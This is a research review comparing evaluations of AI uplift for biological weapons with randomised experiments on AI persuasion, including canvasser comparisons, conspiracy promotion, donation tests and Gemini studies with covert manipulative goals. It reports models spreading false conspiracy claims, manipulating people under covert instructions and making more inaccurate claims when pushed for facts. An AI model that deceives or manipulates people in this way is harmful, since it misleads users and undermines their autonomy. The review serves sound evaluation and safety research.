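*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested whether such gains carry over to physical work. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience and could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use.

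Researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. They blocked AI tools for the internet-only group, including AI summaries in search engines. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

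The preregistered main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with models completed them (5.2%), compared with five people without models (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

Because there were so few successes, the researchers used a statistical model to pool results across all five tasks. They estimated an uplift of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the low completion rates had become clear, so it deserves less weight than the registered result. Other results also suggest some uplift. People with language models were ahead at 21 of the 22 procedural steps tracked. In the task of keeping cells alive, 68.8% of people with language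 models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Those with language models also succeeded about six days sooner.

The trial is strong evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models would let large numbers of untrained people complete this work. The researchers had planned for 40% of the model group to finish the core tasks, and a panel of biology experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) had forecast 27%. Only four of 77 people finished them, so the true rate is unlikely to be above about 13%. The pooled estimate also suggests that model access is unlikely to triple success on a typical task, if one accepts the statistical model behind the estimate.

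The trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. By the usual standards for sample size, detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part. A doubling would matter a great deal for a rare attack with very high casualties.

The trial's conditions also differed from a real attacker's. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and they simplified some tasks, so the core sequence was easier to finish than a real project would be. But 40% of the model group never uploaded an image to ask about, and a determined attacker might learn to use a model better than a paid volunteer does. METR adds that the trial covers only novices. Expert teams using models to design something new are a separate threat model, which is harder to test.

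The null result also reflects the models available at the time. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the participants' chat records and notebooks. The notebooks showed that only 29 people in the model group had used materials and a method that could have worked for one task, although the original coding had counted 56 as choosing the right materials. Since 12 people succeeded, the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41%, which makes hands-on skill look like less of a barrier than the original coding suggested. The models had often given wrong advice, including mistakes that 2026 models no longer make.

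This weakens the argument that the need for practical skill will keep protecting the public as models improve. It doesn't show that newer models would produce more uplift, since novices might still fail at the lab work even with better advice. Only another trial could show that, and there appears to be no published trial with 2026 models.

### Threshold findings without a trial

Developers cannot wait for a trial like this before each release. According to METR, the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, during which four new frontier models came out. METR proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests used for each model are still reliable. It adds that this would be safe only where a developer can tighten safeguards after release, which rules out models whose weights anyone can download.

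Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of Mythos 5.1 shows how a developer decides in the meantime. It used expert and non-expert red teaming, a planning exercise and automated tests, but no randomised laboratory trial. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic regards as notable. On a test with images it scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.22.

From this, Anthropic concluded that the model may have crossed its threshold for significantly helping people with basic technical training to make known weapons. Anthropic did not try to settle whether it had, but "conservatively" treated the threshold as reached and applied the corresponding safeguards, as it had done with Claude Opus 5 in July. If the model is less dangerous than assumed, the main downside is that the safeguards block some legitimate researchers' questions.

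The company found that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed a higher threshold, for replacing the rare specialists needed to develop a new kind of weapon. A mistake here would be more dangerous, and the finding depends largely on expert judgement. Red teamers reported that the model offered few new ideas, made errors of scale and produced over-optimistic plans. The planning exercise is harder to interpret. Five biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using language models, designed a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the teams with a plant specialist from those without, which suggests that the model closed much of the gap in expertise. But the exercise could not measure uplift, because no team worked without the model. The closest substitute for a baseline was that seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without it.

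### The two fields side by side

| | Chemical and biological weapons | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of harm | An attack, counted in deaths and injuries | No agreed unit: votes, money, health, or a belief whose harm people dispute |
| Baseline | A similar person with the internet but no model | No message, a human persuader, or all the persuasion people already meet |
| Who is tested | The would-be user of the model | Usually the person the model talks to |
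| Does refusing the request remove the danger? | Largely, for that model, if users cannot get round the refusal | Often not, because harmful and legitimate requests can be identical |
| Ethical limits | No real weapon and no attack, so only stand-in tasks | Researchers may shift opinions with consent, but may not cause serious losses or swing an election |
| What a null result means | These models did not get these people past this stage by a large margin | This method did not move this audience by much, and other methods and audiences remain |

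The numbers in the third row measure different things. An uplift study gives the model to the person who might misuse it. Most persuasion experiments let the model talk to its target, so they measure efficacy rather than uplift. To match the laboratory trial, researchers would give a model to half of a group of campaigners and count how many voters each half won over. Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of AI with professional canvassers is a step towards this.

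Refusals work better in biology than in persuasion because the dangerous questions are concentrated in a few specialist areas. Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. The public version, Claude Fable 5.1, has safeguards that block high-risk biology, while Mythos 5.1, for vetted researchers, has looser ones. The public version's safeguards remove much of the help this model could give, though someone could still find a way around them or use another developer's model.

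Some persuasive requests also contain a harmful part that a model can leave out. In one of Anthropic's election tests, a user asked for a scene in a novel that included a deceptive phone call about where to vote. Mythos 5.1 helped with the scene but declined to write the call's script, which would have worked just as well outside the novel. A request to make the best case for a congestion charge has no such part. Refusing it would turn away students and residents' groups, and a covert campaign could still get much the same text by asking for a summary of the charge's benefits.

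A null result also rules out more in biology than in persuasion. An attacker must complete every stage, so good evidence that a model doesn't help at a bottleneck is evidence that it doesn't help the attacker complete the whole route, unless the attacker can avoid that stage, for example by recruiting someone with the skill. Persuasion has no stage that everyone must pass through, so a null result there leaves many other ways a model could help untested.

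### Where each argument is weakest

Persuasion researchers have one large advantage over weapons evaluators, even though weapons evaluation looks more rigorous. They can observe the effect they are worried about instead of inferring it from a test score. If a model talks to a thousand volunteers about a congestion charge and their support rises compared with a control group, the model has changed real people's views.

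Evaluators of biological risk never observe a real attack, so every result is a proxy for one. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which argues for measuring how much a model adds to a user's capacity to cause harm, lists serious ethical constraints on "live-fire" trials among the obstacles. Proxies can mislead badly. Novices with models were about four times as accurate as those without on Zhang's computer tasks, but in a separate laboratory study they were no more likely to finish the core sequence. The studies used different tasks and people, so the gap between their results is not an exact measure, but it is large enough to justify caution about inferring danger from test scores. Anthropic plans to retire one automated design test because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work.

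Laboratory results also have to be converted into estimates of real-world risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial that found a fivefold uplift, and associated that result with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The smaller increase may be sensible, since an attacker needs more than laboratory skill, but no trial has tested this judgement.

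Biological weapons and persuasion also differ in which step toward severe harm is disputed. Hardly anyone would dispute that a working biological weapon released in a crowded place would cause severe harm, but people disagree about whether a model's help would ever lead to a working weapon. With persuasion, researchers can establish that the model changed people's minds, and the dispute is over what follows. Linking that change to severe harm requires showing that enough people would hear the message outside an experiment, that the change would last, that they would act on it, and that their actions would do damage.

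So critics of the two fields need different evidence. Someone who doubts biological risk should press for harder and more realistic tasks, because the weak point is using test tasks as a proxy for real-world harm. Long follow-ups and field trials would teach someone who doubts that persuasion is a severe risk more than another study of whether opinions change straight after a chat.

The contrast is less sharp in some cases. When a fraudster uses a model to empty a bank account, the step from persuasion to harm is short because the victim's loss is the harm, but researchers cannot ethically run the full experiment. Persuasion tests also lose their advantage when they have no human targets. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run a manipulative influence campaign and called the test inconclusive, partly because Claude simulated the people being influenced.

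## Randomised experiments on changing people's minds

In the standard persuasion experiment, volunteers rate from 0 to 100 how much they agree with a statement such as "Drivers should pay a charge to enter the city centre". Software then randomly assigns each volunteer to an online chat with a language model that either has instructions to argue for the statement or talks about something neutral. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again.

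Suppose the average rating goes from 45 to 58 after the persuasive chat and from 45 to 46 after the neutral one. Because random assignment keeps the groups comparable, the effect is the difference between the final averages, 58 − 46, or 12 points. Without the neutral group, researchers would attribute all 13 points to the model, including the one that came only from people answering the same question twice.

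In practice, researchers use a regression instead of simple subtraction. It predicts each person's second rating from their first rating, the issue and the group they were in. If people talk to several persuaders, the regression also allows for some persuaders being better than others and some listeners being easier to persuade.

### AI against skilled persuaders

Many early experiments compared models with crowd workers, who do short online tasks for modest pay, so a model may have done better only because the workers weren't trying. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore used the standard design to compare AI with people who had shown unusual skill at persuasion or who persuade for a living. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 listeners, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

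Three of the experiments measured opinions on ten British policy questions. Conversations typically lasted six exchanges and 14 minutes. The AI persuaders were leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade by supplying information. Besides the debaters, the human persuaders included 87 people selected from 1,154 crowd workers in a three-week tournament, and 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm. A typical canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations at work, and the researchers paid the canvassers £140 an hour.

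| Persuaders | Number | Points moved, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Crowd workers selected by tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The models moved people by about 13 points. Their leads are all unlikely to be due to chance. For example, the 95% interval for their lead over the debaters runs from 3.1 to 6.1 points. Coaching made the debaters write longer messages with more facts, but their persuasiveness rose by only about 1 point, which could be due to chance.

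The researchers also estimated an effect for each human persuader, because an average can hide a few exceptional individuals. The best, a coached debater, moved people by an estimated 9.9 points, 4 points less than the AI average in the same experiments. AI was more persuasive than the humans on all ten issues, and significantly so in 45 of the 49 subgroups of listeners that the team examined.

Among listeners who had opposed the statement they discussed, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people, depending on the group. Some listeners would have switched from opposing to supporting on a second rating anyway, so the difference of 16.5 points between AI and human persuaders is more informative than the 48%.

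### Speed, length and the number of claims

The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words in under a second. Over six exchanges, a model wrote nearly 1,800 words and a debater a little over 300.

To find out how much this mattered, the researchers slowed some of the models to the debaters' pace and shortened their messages. The models were bad at keeping to a word limit, so the team corrected the limit every day. If the debaters' average was E, and the model had averaged M words over the share p of conversations already collected, the next day's target was

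ℓ = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

Suppose the debaters averaged 54 words and the model had averaged 60 by the halfway point. The model's new target would be (54 − 30) / 0.5, or 48 words, which would bring its final average to 54.

Under these limits, the model's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The model could still plan its arguments and choose its words, so those abilities alone did not put it ahead of the best human group. Because the experiment changed speed and length together, it cannot show which mattered more.

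The experiment's software blocked copying and pasting so that nobody could pass off AI text as their own, and it stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. Real campaigners can paste in prepared answers. If AI's lead comes from volume, it may be smaller against a campaigner with good prepared text than it was in this experiment.

Hackenburg and colleagues think volume persuades people by adding factual claims. An unrestricted model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and a restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Listeners were also poor at spotting errors. Their sense that a persuader had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that persuader's claims that were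 false.

This is good evidence that claims matter, but 13 averages can't establish that the number of claims is the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' count by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they still made fewer than five. The slowed AI made about 12 and did no better. Either the debaters' claims were more effective, or the debaters had some other advantage that made up for making fewer.

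There are several possible reasons why more claims would persuade more people. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one that matters to a particular listener, or people may take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. The data are consistent with all of these explanations, but which one is correct affects whether the models are engaging in rational persuasion. A listener who finds the relevant fact in a long list has been given a reason, while one who is impressed by the list's length has used a mental shortcut. A model that relies on this shortcut is closer to manipulation, even if every claim is true.

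### What makes one model more persuasive than another

The idea that information is the main factor in persuasion came from an earlier, larger project by an overlapping team. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. They varied the model's size, training and instructions, and the details it had about the listener.

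| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.59 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |
| Picking the reply a second model predicts will persuade best, open models | 2.32 |
| The same method, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Information about the listener | 0.43 |

Size probably doesn't explain the difference in persuasiveness between the two GPT-4o versions, because the researchers believed them to be the same size. The versions differed in post-training, the later stage in which a developer shapes how a model behaves, but OpenAI doesn't publish enough about this stage to show what caused the difference. Among open models with identical post-training, larger ones were reliably more persuasive, but the researchers found no clear relationship between size and persuasiveness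 among commercial models.

People with modest resources could use the method in the middle of the table. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change the listener's mind. At every turn, a persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With this method, a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, moved people by about 9 points instead of about 6, matching the older GPT-4o, a far larger commercial system. A safeguard that only the biggest developers adopt would not stop someone from doing this.

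Telling the model to use facts worked better than seven alternative instructions, including storytelling. Two methods with a strong reputation did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could: moral reframing, which argues from the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the person's experiences and listens.

Instructions to use facts lowered the share of the newer GPT-4o's claims that were accurate to 62%, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers also used statistical methods to pick out the most persuasive combinations of everything they had tried. They estimated that these had an effect of 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4 points across all conditions. Almost 30% of the claims in the most persuasive conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

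The evidence that models persuade by lying is weak. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make facts up, it became no more persuasive, but this was a limited test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across the other conditions, inaccurate claims had no link with persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Most likely, a model pushed to make many factual claims runs short of accurate ones, and listeners don't notice the errors.

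### The dispute over personalisation

A common fear is that persuasive AI will know each voter's weak points and tailor its arguments to them. The 2025 experiments tested this in three ways. Sometimes the model's instructions included the listener's opinion and their reasons for it. Other models were trained on conversations labelled with these details and nine facts about the listener, such as age and party. The most elaborate system used all of this information to choose each reply.

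Together, the personalisation methods added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and none added more than 1 point. The journal version, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, reports an effect of 8.5 points without personalisation, so personalisation increased the effect by about 5%.

Other studies disagree about how persuasive models are. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) cites Matz and colleagues (2024) and Salvi and colleagues (2025) as evidence that models can tailor messages effectively or out-argue people. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) and *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reach less favourable conclusions.

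| Study | What the model adapted to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, 2024 | A psychological profile | Tailoring to an audience worked well |
| Salvi and colleagues, 2025 | Personal data | The model raised agreement more often than human persuaders did |
| Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024 | Data about the user, added to GPT-4's instructions | Persuasive, but not measurably more so than a generic message |
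| Argyle and colleagues, 2025 | Customised messages on contested American issues | Not clearly better than a generic message |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Opinions, reasons and demographic facts | 0.43 points better |

The results conflict less than they seem to. A finding of "not measurably different" is compatible with a gain of 0.43 points, which only a very large experiment could detect. The comparison with human persuaders doesn't separate any benefit of personal data from the other differences between a model and a person. The remaining disagreement, with Matz and colleagues, may be due to the kind of information used, since a personality profile is not the same as a list of opinions and demographic facts.

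The 2025 study is the strongest evidence because of its size and because it compared personalisation with the alternatives. The top of the interval for personalisation, 0.64 points, is far below the bottom of the interval for factual instructions, 1.84. This refutes the claim that personalisation is the main way to make a model more persuasive, at least for the methods the team tried on participants who had no earlier conversations with the model. A chatbot that remembers months of someone's private conversations would have much better material, but none of these experiments gave a model anything like that.

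### True and false beliefs

On policy questions, it is often unclear which way a persuaded person should have moved. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by using a quiz. Of their 1,242 participants, 888 answered ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human persuader. Human persuaders earned a bonus when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for. On each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

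Quiz takers chose the right answer 88.6% of the time when Claude argued for it and 85.1% of the time when a person did. They chose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35.4% of the time when a person did. The figures for the right answer overstate the effect of persuasion, because many quiz takers would have chosen it without help. Still, compared with people who worked alone, quiz takers were more accurate when Claude argued for the right answer and less accurate when it argued for the wrong one.

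Claude's influence faded during the quiz, but the human persuaders' influence did not. Quiz takers may have learned that Claude was unreliable, which is easier to notice when half the advice is bad than when a persuader misleads only occasionally.

Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude was more persuasive because it wrote with more conviction. The 2026 team tested this explanation on its own conversations and found no support for it. Their models used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, and accounting for this language did not reduce the AI's lead. Confidence may matter more when people are choosing between two quiz answers than when they are weighing a policy.

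Conspiracy theories offer another way to separate helpful from harmful persuasion. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in theories such as a faked moon landing, and that the reduction lasted at least two months. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) extends this work to theories that are still taking shape.

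The same method might also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. They did not include a neutral chat for comparison, because similar earlier experiments had found that neutral chats changed people's beliefs very little. They fact-checked the named theories and rated 91% of them false.

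| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Belief after arguments for the theory | Belief after arguments against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Ordinary version | 814 | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Ordinary version, told to argue accurately | 818 | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9% |

When the model wasn't instructed to be accurate, it was about as good at spreading conspiracy beliefs as at reducing them. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made little difference, since the model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations with or without them. People also rated its arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger and more informative than its arguments against them.

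The truth did have one advantage that the averages don't show. Among people who talked to the version without safeguards, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Arguments for a theory tended to persuade people that it might have some truth to it, while arguments against it led a smaller number to abandon it almost completely.

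A single instruction to be accurate made the model about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories but left it about as effective at debunking them. This is compatible with the finding that accuracy adds little to persuasion on policy questions, because both sides of a dispute over a congestion charge have plenty of true facts to use. A model arguing that aircraft trails are a secret programme to control behaviour has very few, so the instruction rules out most of what it could say.

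Under the accuracy instruction, the model still raised belief by 4.6 points, and about 94% of its checkable claims were not clearly false. A model can therefore push people towards a false belief with very little outright lying, by selecting claims that favour one side. The instruction also doesn't protect against someone who writes their own instructions and leaves it out. Refusal is a stronger safeguard; the newer GPT-5.2 almost always declined when Costello and colleagues asked it to promote a conspiracy.

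The new beliefs were easy to reverse. After the experiment, participants had a second conversation in which they learned that the AI had misled them and saw its false claims rebutted. Among those who had talked to the version without safeguards, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. One participant was 49% sure at the start that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, 99% sure after the persuasive chat, and 10% sure after the second conversation.

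### Candidates and money

Opinions on policy are only indirectly related to the decisions that campaigns and fundraisers care about. Lin and colleagues (2025) tested opinions about candidates in *Nature*. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, brief chats moved potential voters in three countries towards the candidate they liked less. As in the policy experiments, facts were more persuasive than good stories.

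Participants knew beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect did not depend on hiding the model's purpose. Nature Asia (2025) quotes a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who point out that the models spread inaccuracies unevenly even when explicitly instructed to be truthful. This could favour one side in an election without anyone planning it.

In the last of their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues measured an action instead of an opinion. They gave each of 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, each person talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 professional canvassers, or to an AI about something unrelated. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity over seven years, so the task was close to their ordinary work. The researchers told Claude to give concrete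 facts about what a donation achieves.

Compared with the neutral chat, Claude raised the average share of the bonus donated by 21.3 percentage points, or about 21p. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p. More people gave something after talking to Claude, and those who gave donated more.

This is the best evidence in these experiments that AI's advantage extends beyond ratings on a screen, but the stake was very small. People may give away 21p of an unexpected pound much more readily than £21 from their bank account. The canvassers also had to type, when they normally make their case out loud. The experiment supports a claim about small, immediate gifts after a text chat, but not about larger ones.

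### What remained months later

In September 2026 the researchers recontacted their participants. In the opinion experiments, 2,782 people rated the same statements again, five to ten months after their conversations.

| | Soon after the conversation | 5 to 10 months later | 95% interval for the later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |

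About 14% of AI's effect remained. AI was still ahead of the human persuaders, whose effect was no longer detectable, but by only 1.5 points. In the earlier 2025 project, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. The two studies used different models and participants, but together their results suggest that most of the change fades within weeks and a small part lasts much longer.

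The fading weakens the case that one conversation can reshape someone's politics. But the remaining effect is hard to explain as politeness, because someone who gives the researchers the answer they seem to want straight after a chat has little reason to do so ten months later. However, the team had not preregistered the follow-up, and the lower end of the interval for AI is close to zero, so the 1.9-point effect should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

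About four and a half months after the experiment, participants received another £1 and again decided how much to donate. Those who had talked to Claude or a canvasser did not give detectably more than those who had not. This may matter little to a fundraiser, because the charity keeps the first gift.

### From paid chats to ordinary life

All of these experiments used people who had agreed to take part, and in nearly all of them the participants were paid. This makes their attention much easier to get than it is for a campaign. Participants in the 2025 project could have stopped after two exchanges and kept their fee, but they stayed for seven on average, so some evidently found the conversation worth having. However, they had already chosen to spend time on an online study. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that people who would never opt in may respond differently, and that 14 minutes of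 sustained argument is hard to reproduce elsewhere.

The conversation itself may be an important part of the effect. In the 2025 project, a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved participants 2.9 points more. GPT-4.5 showed a similar gap. Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from interaction, but their study was smaller. If people skim political messages and avoid political chats, a campaign may get only the smaller effect, and only among those who read the whole message.

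Most participants also discussed an issue only once. In daily life, people can hear about the same subject from friends, newspapers and chatbots for years, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations with AI would add up. The fading in the quiz suggests that people can become wary of a persuader who is often wrong, but they might keep trusting one who is usually right and slants only one subject.

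The listeners also did not hear from an opponent, as they would in an election. The closest thing to a reply was the correction in the conspiracy experiments, which more than cancelled the original persuasion. But the correction came immediately and included a statement that the first AI had been misleading, and a rival campaign could not count on either of these unusual advantages. The result is still a reason to expect smaller effects wherever people hear both sides.

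Finally, even the studies of candidates recorded people's preferences, not how they voted, and a change in rating may not change a vote. Someone who moves from 20 to 33 on a 100-point scale has become less hostile to a policy but would probably still vote against it, while the same 13-point shift from 45 to 58 could change what a person does. To predict an election result, researchers would also need to know how many of the people who moved were close to switching. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the number of people who see a message usually varies far more than its persuasiveness, so the reach of these systems may matter more than the few points that separate them from a good debater.

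## Experiments on manipulative methods and on what people then do

Most of those experiments had models argue from facts, and most measured persuasion by an on-screen rating. They don't show whether manipulative tactics would work better than ordinary argument, or whether people act on what a model has persuaded them of.

Akbulut and colleagues tested both manipulative methods and what people then did, in nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro covering public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India. In each study, software assigned participants to three groups of about equal size. One group talked to a model that had a covert goal and was told to use particular manipulative tactics. Another talked to a model that also had a covert goal but was told not to deceive anyone and was not told to use manipulative tactics. The third read information cards that favoured one side. Google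 DeepMind draws on the same method when it checks its models against a safety threshold for manipulation.

### One person's path through the finance study

A participant in Britain believes she is testing an AI investment platform. She must divide an imaginary £1,000 between two invented funds to make the most profit over five years. The Global Market Fund holds the world's 500 largest companies and might gain 8% in a good year or lose 2% in a bad one. The Future Innovation Fund buys younger technology companies and might gain or lose 25%. She puts 60% into the Global Market Fund.

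Suppose her model has instructions to favour the risky fund. She has to exchange at least five messages with it before moving on. In the card group, she would instead have read three cards praising the risky fund and three criticising the steady one.

She then divides the £1,000 again. If she now puts more than half in the risky fund, the researchers count her belief as flipped. Had the model favoured the steady fund, which she already preferred, they would have counted her belief as strengthened if she moved at least half of the remaining distance to 100%, so from 60% to 80% or more. The rule is uneven, because a person who starts at 96% qualifies by moving two points, while someone who goes from 5% to 45% in the model's direction hasn't flipped and so doesn't count.

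Next, the software locks her plan and offers her a talk with a professional adviser about applying it to her own savings. She also receives a second £1 bonus. She can keep it or invest some or all of it in her plan, which she is told the platform will run on past market prices. An invested pound becomes £2 if the plan gains more than 5%, becomes 50p if it loses more than 5%, and stays at £1 otherwise. The platform never runs the plan, and she learns this in a debriefing with a video and a compulsory quiz.

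Neither of these actions is clearly harmful. A participant who invests her bonus gains £1 if the investment does well and loses 50p if it does badly, so investing is sensible unless she thinks the bad outcome is more than twice as likely as the good one. The measure also appears to count any money she invests in her own plan, whichever fund the model favoured, so it may measure her confidence more than her obedience to the model. A person who asks for a human adviser after a manipulative chat may be protecting herself, but the study counts this as a success for the model.

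### More manipulation, similar results

The percentages below are calculated from Akbulut and colleagues' published counts. The rows for flipped beliefs cover people who initially disagreed with the model or cards, and those for strengthened beliefs cover everyone else.

| | Told to manipulate | Covert goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: belief flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
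| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: agreed to donate | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: belief flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: belief strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: belief flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
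| Health: gave up bonus for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The paper reports these results as odds ratios, which make the differences look larger than percentages do. In finance, beliefs strengthened for 316 people and did not for 328 with the manipulative model (49%), compared with 99 and 489 with the cards (17%). The odds ratio is 4.76, while the percentage is just under three times as high.

In the policy studies, the only ones where the researchers counted tactics, 30.3% of Gemini's replies contained at least one of the eight tactics when it was told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the covert goal. Yet the two versions had much the same effect on people, differing significantly in only three of the 12 rows, all about beliefs (strengthened beliefs in finance, and both kinds of change in health). The extra manipulation did not detectably change what people did in any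 row.

This is the main evidence that propensity and efficacy can vary independently. Cutting the rate of manipulative replies by two-thirds might not make a model any less persuasive, and a low rate doesn't show that a model has little influence.

The study is weaker evidence that manipulation doesn't work. The 95% interval for the difference in flipped policy beliefs, calculated from the published counts, runs from about −3 to +10 percentage points, so the instructions to manipulate could have had a substantial effect. The goal-only model also used manipulative tactics. If these were spread randomly across replies, 37% of its five-reply conversations would contain at least one, compared with 84% for the manipulative model. The study therefore compares more manipulation with less, and had no group that talked to a model arguing for a side without manipulation.

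Counting errors also obscure any link between manipulative methods and what people then do. Another language model did the counting. It agreed with experts on 95% of clear examples, but with human raters on only 57% of a harder set of replies that an earlier version had flagged. In a small check, the experts' agreement with the model was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and their agreement with lay raters was no better than chance. If people can't agree on whether a reply appeals to guilt, a count of such appeals will look only loosely related to anything else.

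### Which tactics went with a change of mind

Akbulut and colleagues also looked at whether people changed more in conversations where a given tactic appeared. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in the model's direction. Two tactics were associated with more change: speaking ill of an out-group and making people doubt their surroundings, for example by casting suspicion on the news media.

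The researchers randomly assigned the instructions, but the model chose when to use each tactic, so the correlations don't show that fear and guilt backfire. The model may have turned to guilt when a person was already resisting, in which case the resistance caused the guilt-tripping. It may also have been easier for the model to blame an out-group when discussing policies on which people were more open to persuasion. The researchers tested many pairs of tactic and outcome without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the links may be due to chance. They also revised the correlations after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

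To settle the question, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a model that gives only the facts or to one that gives the same facts and also tries to make them feel guilty.

### Differences between subjects and countries

Compared with the cards, the model had the most influence in finance and the least in health, where the goal-only version strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safety training on medical topics made it stick closely to its script. Participants rated it as more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects.

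The cards account for part of the ranking. In finance they presented the views of supposed analysts and strengthened only 17% of beliefs, while in health they presented supposed reviews by other users and strengthened 58%. In raw rates, the manipulative model strengthened beliefs most often in health and least often in finance, the reverse of the headline order, though finance still comes first for flipped beliefs. The tasks differ too much for these raw rates to rank the domains by danger, but they show how much a claim about "the riskiest domain" can depend on what the researchers compared the model with.

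Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while UK and US results differed from each other in five of 12. Indian participants were more likely to take the actions they were offered in the policy and health studies, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs.

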